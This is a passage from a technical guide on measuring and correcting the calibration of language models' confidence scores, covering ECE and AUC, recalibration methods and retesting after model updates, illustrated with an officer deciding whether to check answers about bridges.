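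To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, they built a test called LifeEval. It gives the model a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, and asks for a guess at the age of death. The model also has to estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

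$$p=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the probability that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence changed in the right direction but not by enough.

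Some models had probably memorized the life tables. Strong signs of this appeared in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses. But the pattern remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the responses without such signs. They note that people show the same pattern, and that it arises whenever confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. This is a problem for the officer because the scores are most inflated on the hard questions, where checking matters most.

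Errors can be much larger in small models, which developers use when they need to run a model on their own hardware. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared verbalized confidence with token probabilities in five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using several wordings of each task. Their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, verbalized confidence |
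|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Verbalized confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy for every model, and a second way of asking for the number gave the same pattern. A small model can therefore give a very high number on a question it has little chance of getting right. On four easier tasks, though, verbalized confidence usually did about as well as token probability or better, so these results don't show that token probability is the better source in general.

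### What verbalized confidence tracks

Readers will naturally take "85% confident" as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026) tested this interpretation in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model first answered a question and gave its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran calculated two AUCs for the initial confidence, one measuring how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and the other how well it separates answers the model later gave from those it withheld.

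Verbalized confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, its AUC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities identified right answers better than verbalized confidence did, with AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68 for the two kinds of verbalized confidence.

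Verbalized confidence might predict the model's choice to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness simply because the choice depends on it. This would happen if verbalized confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withheld an answer whenever the estimate fell below some threshold. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from verbalized confidence whatever the token probabilities could predict. If the explanation were right, the remainder should be noise. For confidence given on a scale of labeled categories, the remainder still predicted the model's choice (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUC 0.49).

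The test relies on token probabilities capturing nearly all the information about correctness that verbalized confidence contains. This is plausible for models that answer directly, but less so for reasoning models, where verbalized confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison. The basic pattern still appeared in 15 of 16 cases with reasoning models. Kumaran also examined the internal activations of one model, Gemma 4, just after it had answered and before it received the second prompt. A simple classifier using these activations predicted the later choice with an AUC of about 0.94, but correctness with an AUC of only 0.66.

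Verbalized confidence still has some use, because it usually separates right answers from wrong ones a little better than chance, and much better in some reasoning models. But an officer shouldn't treat a high number as a second opinion on the bridge, because it mostly predicts that the same model would give the answer again if it could say "I don't know" instead.

Models also give higher confidence to an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models MMLU questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases such as "very high".

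Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the answer as the user's when asking for a score, which lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. The change is easy to make and worth trying, but their test may overstate its benefit. They asked about all four options of every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence will reduce the ECE on such a set. On questions that a model usually gets right, where Michael and colleagues found underconfidence, the same change could make calibration worse.

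One of the six tests by Michael and colleagues may show the same bias. They gave models a question and an answer from an existing collection, told them the answer was their own, and asked for the probability that it was correct. Of these answers, 52% were correct. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates averaged 96%, and o3's averaged 54%. They did not run a version in which the models were told the answers were someone else's, so it is unclear how much of Claude Sonnet 4's error comes from being told they were its own.

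### The same answer under different prompts

The wording of the prompt affects the score even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026) showed this for token probabilities in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations in total. They kept each answer and its label (right or wrong) fixed and changed only the text before the answer. One version contained just the question. The other was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it is correct.

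| | Question only | Prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUC | 0.568 | 0.757 |

The ECE is nearly the same in both columns, but the errors are in opposite directions. The scores were too low on average in 18 of the 20 combinations with the question only, and too high in all 20 with the full prompt. The AUC also changed, so the prompt affected which answers got the higher scores and not just the overall level. Most of the shift came from changing the instruction, and very little from changing the position of the answer.

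Verbalized confidence for the same answers had an AUC of 0.702, higher than the token score's AUC in the first column and lower than the one in the second. The prompt changed which source had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. When the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter instead of writing the answer out, the shift was smaller for most of them, and the source with the higher AUC never changed.

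Verbalized confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and asked the models to rate them. On trivia questions, confidence was 11 points higher when a correct answer was in its standard form than when it was in another accepted form. This difference was larger than the gap between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, which was only 6 points across all four collections.

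Irrelevant remarks in the prompt can also affect verbalized confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that adding expressions of approval or criticism raised it without bringing it closer to the token probabilities. Even without such remarks, the average correlation between the two measures on individual answers was only 0.135 across eight tasks with a fixed set of answers, so neither can substitute for the other. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* also finds that reliability depends strongly on how the developer asks, but it reports that some prompts produce well-calibrated scores.

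### Why the 2023 result was different

Many developers ask models for a number because of an influential result in *Just Ask for Calibration*. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on human feedback, meaning people's preferences between responses. They concluded that verbalized confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, often with half the ECE. These are their ECEs for GPT-4.

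| Questions | Models' probabilities, estimated from samples | Verbalized, one guess | Verbalized, best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

For the last column, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the score is the highest of those probabilities. Listing alternatives helped a lot on the two harder sets, and it still takes little effort to try.

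The study conflicts less with the 2026 results than it seems to, because it didn't use token probabilities. Most of the companies didn't provide them, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer. They found that verbalized confidence did better than agreement among repeated samples. Müller and colleagues found the reverse, also with ten samples. The types of questions probably explain much of the difference in results. Tian and colleagues used short factual questions, on which a model can repeat the same misconception ten times and get a score of 100%. The later study used questions that required many steps of reasoning, where mistakes are more likely to differ between attempts. Neither group tested this explanation, and they also used different models.

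Difficulty and model size explain part of the disagreement with Karmakar and Chatterjee. The largest errors they found in verbalized confidence came from small models on questions the models mostly got wrong. On easier tasks, neither source had a consistent advantage. Even in 2023, the result varied by model. Claude 1, for example, had a higher ECE on SciQ with verbalized confidence than with sampling (0.265 against 0.216).

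Training a model to be a chat assistant can make its token probabilities less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after this training. On MMLU, the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.103 to 0.245 for the largest Gemma 3 model they tested. Müller and colleagues found that such training often pushes nearly all of the probability onto one option, whatever the question. But the effect differs between developers, and DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning models largely avoided it. How well verbalized confidence compares with token probabilities can therefore depend on the model. Verbalized confidence can also get worse with training. Zhang and colleagues found that its ECE was 0.287 in instruction-trained models and 0.191 in the versions without that training.

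The prompt is the remaining condition. Kim and Kang used the confidence prompt from the 2023 study, and whether verbalized confidence or token probability performed better still depended on where they read the token score. There is no general answer to which is better, so a designer has to compare them for a particular model, prompt and type of question.

### A procedure for measuring the score

The measurement should come as close as possible to the tool that officers will use.

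1. Fix the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the method of getting the score, and use exactly these in the test. In the experiment by Kim and Kang, a threshold set with one prompt would have been meaningless with the other.

2. Collect a held-out set of questions that resembles real use, with the same topics and the same mix of easy and hard ones. For the officer's tool, these could be past questions about bridges to which the engineers know the answers. With 200 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3 points. But if the 200 scores are spread evenly over ten bins, the accuracy in each bin has a standard error of about 9 points, and even a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of around 0.07. Some of the error of the best models in the table from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who also used 200 questions, may be chance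 of this kind.

3. Define a correct answer before looking at any scores. For a long answer, this means choosing the claim that the score refers to. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting answers that contain it, accuracy fell by 11 points. In one of the scoring-context comparisons, this moved the difference in ECE between verbalized and token confidence by 0.181. Automatic grading can also fail outright. Karmakar and Chatterjee used a program that read only the first character of each response. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88%, and nearly all of it came back when they graded the same responses properly.

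4. Count the missing scores and state how the analysis treats them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave each refusal a confidence of 25% and a random answer, whereas Michael and colleagues left out responses they couldn't read. Leaving them out will flatter a model that fails to give a score mainly on hard questions.

5. Report the ECE with its bins, the AUC, and the direction of the error. The direction is the mean score minus the accuracy:

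$$\text{signed error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)$$

A positive value means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

6. Repeat the calculation for easy and hard questions separately, and for each important topic.

The last step matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in the earlier example of 1,000 answers with a score of 85%. They can also cancel when the scores differ. Suppose the test has 100 hard questions about bridges, with scores of 72% and an accuracy of 52%, and 100 easy ones, with scores of 78% and an accuracy of 98%. The mean score and the overall accuracy are both 75%, so the signed error is zero. With bins 10 points wide, all 200 answers fall in the same bin, so the ECE is also zero. But the scores are 20 points too high on the hard questions and 20 points too low on the easy ones. Since every score is below the officer's break-even point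 of 80%, the officer will check everything, spending 100 hours on the easy answers to prevent 10 hours of rerouting. The AUC is 0.81 because the easy questions get slightly higher scores. The scores therefore already distinguish the two groups, and recalibration can use that difference.

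## Correcting the score and rechecking it after each model update

Once the designer has measured a score's error, the easiest fix is to change the displayed number without changing the model. Suppose the held-out set contains 200 answers with a score of 90%, and 150 of them are correct. The display should then show 75% whenever the model's score is 90%. This estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/200}=0.031$, so its 95% interval is about 69% to 81%.

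The officer should spend the hour checking the answer about the bridges, because the corrected score of 75% is below the officer's break-even point of 80%. At the uncorrected 90%, the officer would have put the answer straight into the plan.

### Ways to fit a correction

Raw scores take many values, so the developer needs a rule that converts each one. The common rules differ mainly in how many numbers the developer has to estimate from the held-out answers.

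Histogram binning repeats the calculation above for every bin. The developer sorts the held-out answers into bins by raw score and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. This works for a calibration error of any shape, but each bin needs enough answers of its own. Ten bins, each as precise as the one in the example, would take about 2,000 answers.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

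$$\hat{c}=\sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c)+b\bigr),\qquad \text{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logit maps a score between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The slope $a$ then spreads the scores out or pulls them together, $b$ shifts them all up or down, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. The developer chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

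Temperature scaling uses one number, $T$, in the formula $\hat{c}=\sigma(\text{logit}(c)/T)$. A $T$ above 1 pulls every score toward 50%. Temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with $a=1/T$ and $b=0$.

The following table compares a temperature correction with a Platt correction. Both turn 90% into 75%.

| Raw score | Temperature scaling, $T=2$ | Platt scaling, $a=1$, $b=-1.10$ |
|---|---|---|
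| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 55% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | 57% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 81% | 86% |

The 200 answers scored 90% fit both curves equally well, so the developer can't use them to tell which curve is right for other scores. That requires held-out answers with scores across the whole range.

The table also shows that temperature scaling in this form can't move a score across 50%. If a model's score is 90% and it is right 20% of the time, temperature scaling can lower the score only to 50%, which is still 30 points too high. This weakness probably explains some of the results in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which fitted four corrections to the verbalized confidence of small open models on half of the answers and tested them on the other half.

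| Model and questions | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |

Isotonic regression, in the fifth column, fits a series of steps that never go down as the raw score rises. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes it as histogram binning that learns where the bins should start and end. Platt scaling did well in all four cases, while temperature scaling did well only on MMLU, where the raw error was much smaller. Histogram binning made the MMLU scores worse, possibly because some bins contained too few answers. The code revision study also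 found temperature scaling generally ineffective. With its larger fitting sets, however, histogram binning and isotonic regression came within 0.01 to 0.03 of Platt scaling's ECE.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labelled answers each method needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its published value. Temperature scaling needed 10 per group of questions, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, stopped improving with more data. Platt scaling did better than it from 40 answers per group, and with 320 had an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling.

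These figures come from one model and a loose target. They are the minimum for an improvement, and a designer needs more data before trusting any displayed number. A bin with 40 answers, 30 of them correct, would also display 75%, but with an interval of about 13 points either way. Platt scaling is a sensible default for a held-out set of a few hundred answers.

The developer must also test the correction on answers that were not used to fit it. Displaying 75% for the 200 answers in the example gives zero error because the 75% was calculated from those same answers.

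### What a correction can't repair

A correction that keeps the scores in the same order has no effect on discrimination. Suppose $f$ is strictly increasing, so a higher raw score always gets a higher corrected score. Then

$$f(c_i)>f(c_j)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad c_i>c_j,$$

and ties remain ties. The AUC formula depends only on these comparisons, so every term in its sum stays the same. If the officer has time to check 30 of 100 answers and starts from the lowest scores, the correction leaves the same 30 answers at the bottom. It helps the officer decide how many answers to check, but not which ones to check first.

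Temperature scaling of a single score always keeps the scores in the same order, and Platt scaling does so if its slope is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a positive slope for all 22 of its combinations of small model and task. A negative slope would mean that answers with higher scores were wrong more often. Histogram binning and isotonic regression can give several raw scores the same corrected value, and these ties can lower the AUC.

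When the developer applies temperature scaling to the probabilities of all the answer letters, the order of scores between questions can change. *SupportCal* (2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) both note that the scaling never changes which option the model chooses within a question. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 69%, 31%, 0% and 0%, and those of another 82%, 6%, 6% and 6%. With $T=2$, the top scores become 60% and 55%, which reverses their order. The AUC can therefore rise or fall, and the developer should measure it again after the correction.

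The developer can improve discrimination by basing the correction on information that the raw score lacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers scored 85%, correcting the 100 answers about bridges separately would show them at 40% and the other 900 at 90%, raising the AUC from 0.5 to 0.68. But each group then needs its own labelled answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that splitting the data this way increases the risk of overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

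### A near-zero error that may mean little

*IDRAAK* (Ahir, 2026) shows why the designer should measure the AUC along with the ECE. It tested procedures for deciding whether two texts differ in meaning, most of them using GPT-4o mini. Five procedures judged 700 pairs of everyday sentences in seven languages. The ECE of their confidence scores ranged from 0.120 to 0.464, and Platt scaling brought it below 0.02 in every case. For a single prompt to GPT-4o mini, the ECE fell from 0.452 to 0.013.

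On these sentences, though, only 51% of that prompt's answers were right, so its raw scores must have averaged about 96%. A correction that displayed 51% for every pair would have an ECE near zero, like Score A earlier. Ahir gives no AUC for the scores, so it is unclear how much they still varied after the correction. He suggests using a threshold on the corrected score to choose which cases go to a human reviewer, but if nearly all the scores are close to 51%, the reviewer will get almost every case or almost none.

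After isotonic regression, the expected calibration error was 0.000 for all five procedures. Ahir says he fitted the corrections on validation data, but isotonic regression produces zeros like these when the developer tests it on the same answers used to fit it. On new answers, chance alone would leave some error. The results are convincing evidence that the raw scores were overconfident, but they don't reliably show how much the correction improved them.

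### Steering the model's stated confidence

A developer with access to the model's internals can also try to change the confidence score before the model writes it. Miao and Ungar (2026) did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. Their method uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

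Researchers first trained a probe, a simple linear formula that estimates from a model's activations how often the model will answer a question correctly. To measure its actual accuracy, they had the model attempt each question 50 times. For one of the models, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

To find a way to adjust the model's stated confidence, they asked for it under 11 different instructions and compared the activations behind high and low answers to the same question. Adding a multiple of the average difference to the activations raised or lowered the stated confidence. On mathematics problems, this could raise Llama-3.1-8B's average from 45% to 86% or lower it to 18%. For each new question, they chose the multiple that should make the stated confidence match the probe's estimate.

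| Model, mathematics problems | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4- to 7-fold improvement, but the figures in the table show improvements of about 4-, 11- and 3-fold. In principle, steering can improve discrimination as well as calibration, because the probe captures information missing from the stated number.

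A designer may not need steering to benefit from the probe. Miao and Ungar had already calibrated the probe's estimate with isotonic regression, so a tool could display it directly. Their comparison of methods doesn't include that option or Platt scaling of the unsteered number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, which also intervened inside the model, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than the best steering in all four cases in the earlier table. Steering makes more sense when the model has to state its confidence in its own text and the developer can't replace the number afterwards.

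The test also measured something other than what the officer asked about. Miao and Ungar asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem, without letting it solve the problem first, and averaged 50 replies. This measures the model's confidence that it can answer a question like this one, regardless of which answer it later gives. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, steering the confidence made its answers less accurate.

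### The same correction after an update

According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), calibrated scores should remain reliable on new data of the same kind. Updating the model breaks that condition because a different model now produces the answers and scores.

Suppose the officer's tool switches to a new model. The designer runs the 200 questions again, and the new model also gives every answer a score of 90%, but now 180 are correct. The raw score is now accurate, but the old correction still lowers it to 75% on the display. Officers who follow the display will spend 200 hours checking answers to prevent 20 errors that would have caused 100 hours of rerouting.

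The designer has to decide whether the change from 150 to 180 could be chance. A simple test divides the difference in accuracy by its standard error:

$$z=\frac{0.90-0.75}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.75\times0.25}{200}+\dfrac{0.90\times0.10}{200}}}=\frac{0.15}{0.037}\approx 4.0$$

If nothing had changed, a $z$ value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 4 would almost never occur. With 30 answers per version and the same two accuracies, the standard error is 0.096 and $z$ is about 1.6, which is not enough to rule out chance. With so few answers, the test would miss a real change from 75% to 90% about two-thirds of the time.

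Detecting smaller changes takes far more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 90%, the designer needs about 100 answers per version, and about 1,100 for a rise from 75% to 80%. So a retest with 200 answers that finds no change rules out a large change but not a small one.

Using the same questions for both versions usually makes the test more sensitive, because the questions' difficulty cancels out. Suppose 40 of the 200 answers went from wrong to right and 10 went from right to wrong. The net gain is 30. If the two versions were equally accurate, its standard error would be about $\sqrt{40+10}=7.1$, so $z$ rises to 4.2. Counting the two kinds of change separately also shows the 10 new errors, which can't be seen in the overall accuracy.

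### Evidence on how confidence changes between versions

The first large update to a model's confidence often happens before release, when developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's token probabilities on MMLU questions were well calibrated before this post-training and less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later found the same change in open models, and Miao and Ungar report that verbalized confidence is also more inflated in the instruction-trained versions of the models they studied.

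For later updates, Scale Labs' public *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy on 2,500 expert-level questions and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. The error is similar to ECE but squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an online overview of the benchmark, reports that GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%. The University of Sydney (2026) gives 25.3% for GPT-5. Scale Labs lists calibration errors of 89, 72 and 50 points, respectively, at those accuracies. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale's February 2026 figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The last column of the table shows the calibration error a model would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

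| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

Calibration error fell between versions for both companies' models, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-4o's error was 8 points lower than it would have been if the model had always claimed to be certain. For GPT-5, this gap was 25 points, so its stated confidence became more realistic. Gemini's error fell by 22 points almost entirely because the model got more questions right, while its gap shrank from 6 points to 4. A designer who saw only the falling error might conclude that Gemini had become better at judging its own answers.

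Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a low calibration error either. Scale Labs lists two systems with nearly equal accuracy (46.50% and 46.44%) but calibration errors of 20 and 51. The exact figures don't apply to ordinary questions, because the organizers kept only questions that leading models had failed. The encyclopedia article also cites an investigation suggesting that around 30% of the answer key for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly will be marked wrong and look overconfident.

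### Evidence on other behavior that changes between versions

Several studies from 2026 measured behavior other than confidence scores before and after updates. They show how much two versions of a product can differ, but they can't show how a confidence score will change.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and by 53 points between a pair of Gemini models, on 60 submissions. Running the same version again changed the verdict on no more than 5 of about 24 papers. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap between the two Opus versions, which was 79 points with that instruction.

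The two Opus versions agreed much better on how to rank the 57 papers than on how many to accept. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. If a confidence score changed in the same way, recalibration could correct most of the error, because the scores would have shifted but largely kept their order. This is only an analogy, since a rating of a paper isn't a probability that an answer is correct. Guo recommends revalidating any threshold against human decisions for each version.

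A newer version can also be worse. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested how well three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models reproduced results from human surveys. The newest, Llama 3.3, got the direction of the result right in 10 of 14 cases (71.4%), against 13 of 14 (92.9%) for each of the older two. With so few cases, the ranking of the models means little. In this study, "calibration" means agreement with survey data, not confidence in answers.

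If developers could predict which answers an update would break, they could recheck only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looks for a way to predict, across six pairs of open models, which questions the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong. In one example, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but the new one answered "howler monkey".

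Researchers compared the new model's confidence with other signals, such as the difference between the two versions' probabilities for the same text. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the versions' probabilities added useful information more often. No signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely did better than the best one alone.

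The results for programming are especially uncertain, because one of the two test sets contained only 10 to 17 newly broken answers per update. The signals also require access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give. Sheng and Lu measured changes in correctness and used confidence only to predict them, so they don't report whether the confidence scores stayed calibrated. Their result is a good reason to retest the officer's tool on a broad set of questions, not only those whose answers look likely to break.

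None of these studies tested whether a correction fitted to one model version still works on the next. The evidence that scores and related behavior can change is strong enough to justify a retest, but it doesn't show how large the change typically is.

### Drift within a conversation

The score might also change during a single conversation, even without a model update. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models a question and then requested four elaborations, such as the reasons for the answer. Between the first and fifth turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1 points, but neither increase was statistically significant.

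The large changes in calibration error that Harshavardhan also reports are hard to believe. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.355 to 0.629 while its average confidence hardly changed, so most of the rise probably came from how the experiment graded the answers. In a control condition, Gemini answered the same questions five times in separate conversations, and its ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005. A model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier attempts, so it can't have learned from them, though Harshavardhan calls the fall a natural improvement that longer conversations suppress.

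The multi-turn test used only 15 questions per model, and a third of them were open-ended with no single correct answer, so calibration error has no clear meaning for them. The abstract and the main text also give different test results for Gemini's change in confidence. The study therefore doesn't establish how much confidence drifts in a conversation. But other changes to the prompt do affect scores, so the designer should still either test the score at the point in the conversation where officers will see it, or get it through a separate call containing only the question and answer.

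### What readers have learned about the old version

Even a perfect correction solves only part of the problem, because people who use a tool every day learn where it goes wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can make the system more accurate and still make the person and the system perform worse together, if it introduces errors where the person has learned to trust the system. They found this effect in experiments with people and proposed training new versions with an extra penalty for errors that the old version didn't make.

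For example, suppose the old version got all 80 questions about steel bridges right and all 20 about masonry bridges wrong. Officers learned to check only the answers about masonry bridges, which took 20 hours and caught every error. The new version gets all 20 masonry questions right but 10 of the steel ones wrong.

| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
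| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Hours spent checking | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Hours lost to errors | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 70 | 50 |

Accuracy has risen by 10 points, but officers who keep their old habits lose 50 more hours than before the update. A recalibrated score of 90% on every answer would lead them to stop checking, which would save 20 of those hours but still leave them worse off than before. To do better, they need a score that separates the 10 errors from the other answers, or at least a warning that the errors are now in the steel bridges.

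Officers also learn what the displayed numbers mean. If the tool shows raw scores, an experienced officer may come to read "90%" as "about 75%" and will keep doing so after an update has made the 90% accurate. A corrected score can keep the same meaning across versions, but only if the designer refits the correction after each update. When a tool switches from raw to corrected scores, the designer should tell officers, or they may discount a number that has already been lowered.

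### A procedure for updates

1. Fix the version. The designer should request a particular dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and keep the prompt and settings the same. Providers also update models under unchanged names, as Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out, so the tool should run some of the held-out questions on a regular schedule even when nobody has announced an update. Kaplan studied harmful tendencies and not confidence, but one of his results is a useful warning. After he trained a model on harmful advice, the change in its behavior was almost invisible with its reasoning switched on and clear with it switched off. The reasoning setting is therefore one of the settings to fix.

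2. Set the limits before seeing any results. For the officer, the answers that matter most are those displayed at 80% or more, because nobody will check them. A reasonable limit is that the whole 95% interval for their accuracy must lie above 80%. With 200 such answers, at least 170 must be correct. The score must also discriminate. With 150 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUC below about 0.59 can't be distinguished from guessing.

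3. Run the current version twice on the same questions. The difference between the two runs shows how much results vary when nothing has changed, which Kaplan calls a null test. He cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version disagreed with itself in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

4. Test the new version before switching. The designer should use the same questions, along with some new ones in case the old ones have entered the model's training data. The results should include the signed error with the old correction, the AUC, and the number of answers that went from right to wrong, separately for each important topic. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's test, the overall score across seven kinds of behavior didn't move, although individual ones did.

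5. Refit the correction on part of the answers and test it on the rest. If the AUC has fallen, refitting won't bring it back, and the designer needs a different source for the score or should stay with the old version.

6. Tell readers what has changed. A short notice should give the date of the switch and name the topics on which the tool has become less reliable. A higher average accuracy is not enough, because officers will apply it to steel bridges as well.

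7. Keep collecting labels after the switch. Officers will mostly check answers with low displayed confidence, so their checks reveal little about the high scores. The engineers should therefore also check a random sample of the answers that officers accept without checking.

8. Withdraw the score if it fails a limit. If the provider has retired the old version and the new score doesn't pass, the tool should show the answer without a score until a new correction passes the test. Officers should know that the score is missing because it failed, since many of them will otherwise go on trusting the answers as they did when the score was high.

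## What a miscalibrated score does to decisions

An error in the score harms the officer only when it changes what the officer does. Suppose that for a road move, a check still takes one hour and always finds any mistake, but acting on a wrong answer loses ten hours instead of five. If an answer is right with probability $p$, using it unchecked loses $10(1-p)$ hours on average. That is less than the hour for a check when $p$ is above 90%, so an officer who treats the displayed score as $p$ will check everything below 90%.

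| Displayed score | Share actually right | What the officer does | Average cost (hours) | Lowest possible cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | Uses the answer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 97% | Checks | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 80% | Checks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 99% | 92% | Uses the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The officer skips a worthwhile check in the first row and makes one that wasn't worthwhile in the second. The scores in the last two rows are also wrong, but a correct score would have led to the same action.

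In general, if a check costs $C$ and a wrong answer costs $L$, the break-even point is $t=1-C/L$. When the score and the true probability are on opposite sides of $t$, the extra cost per answer is

$$L\,|p-t|$$

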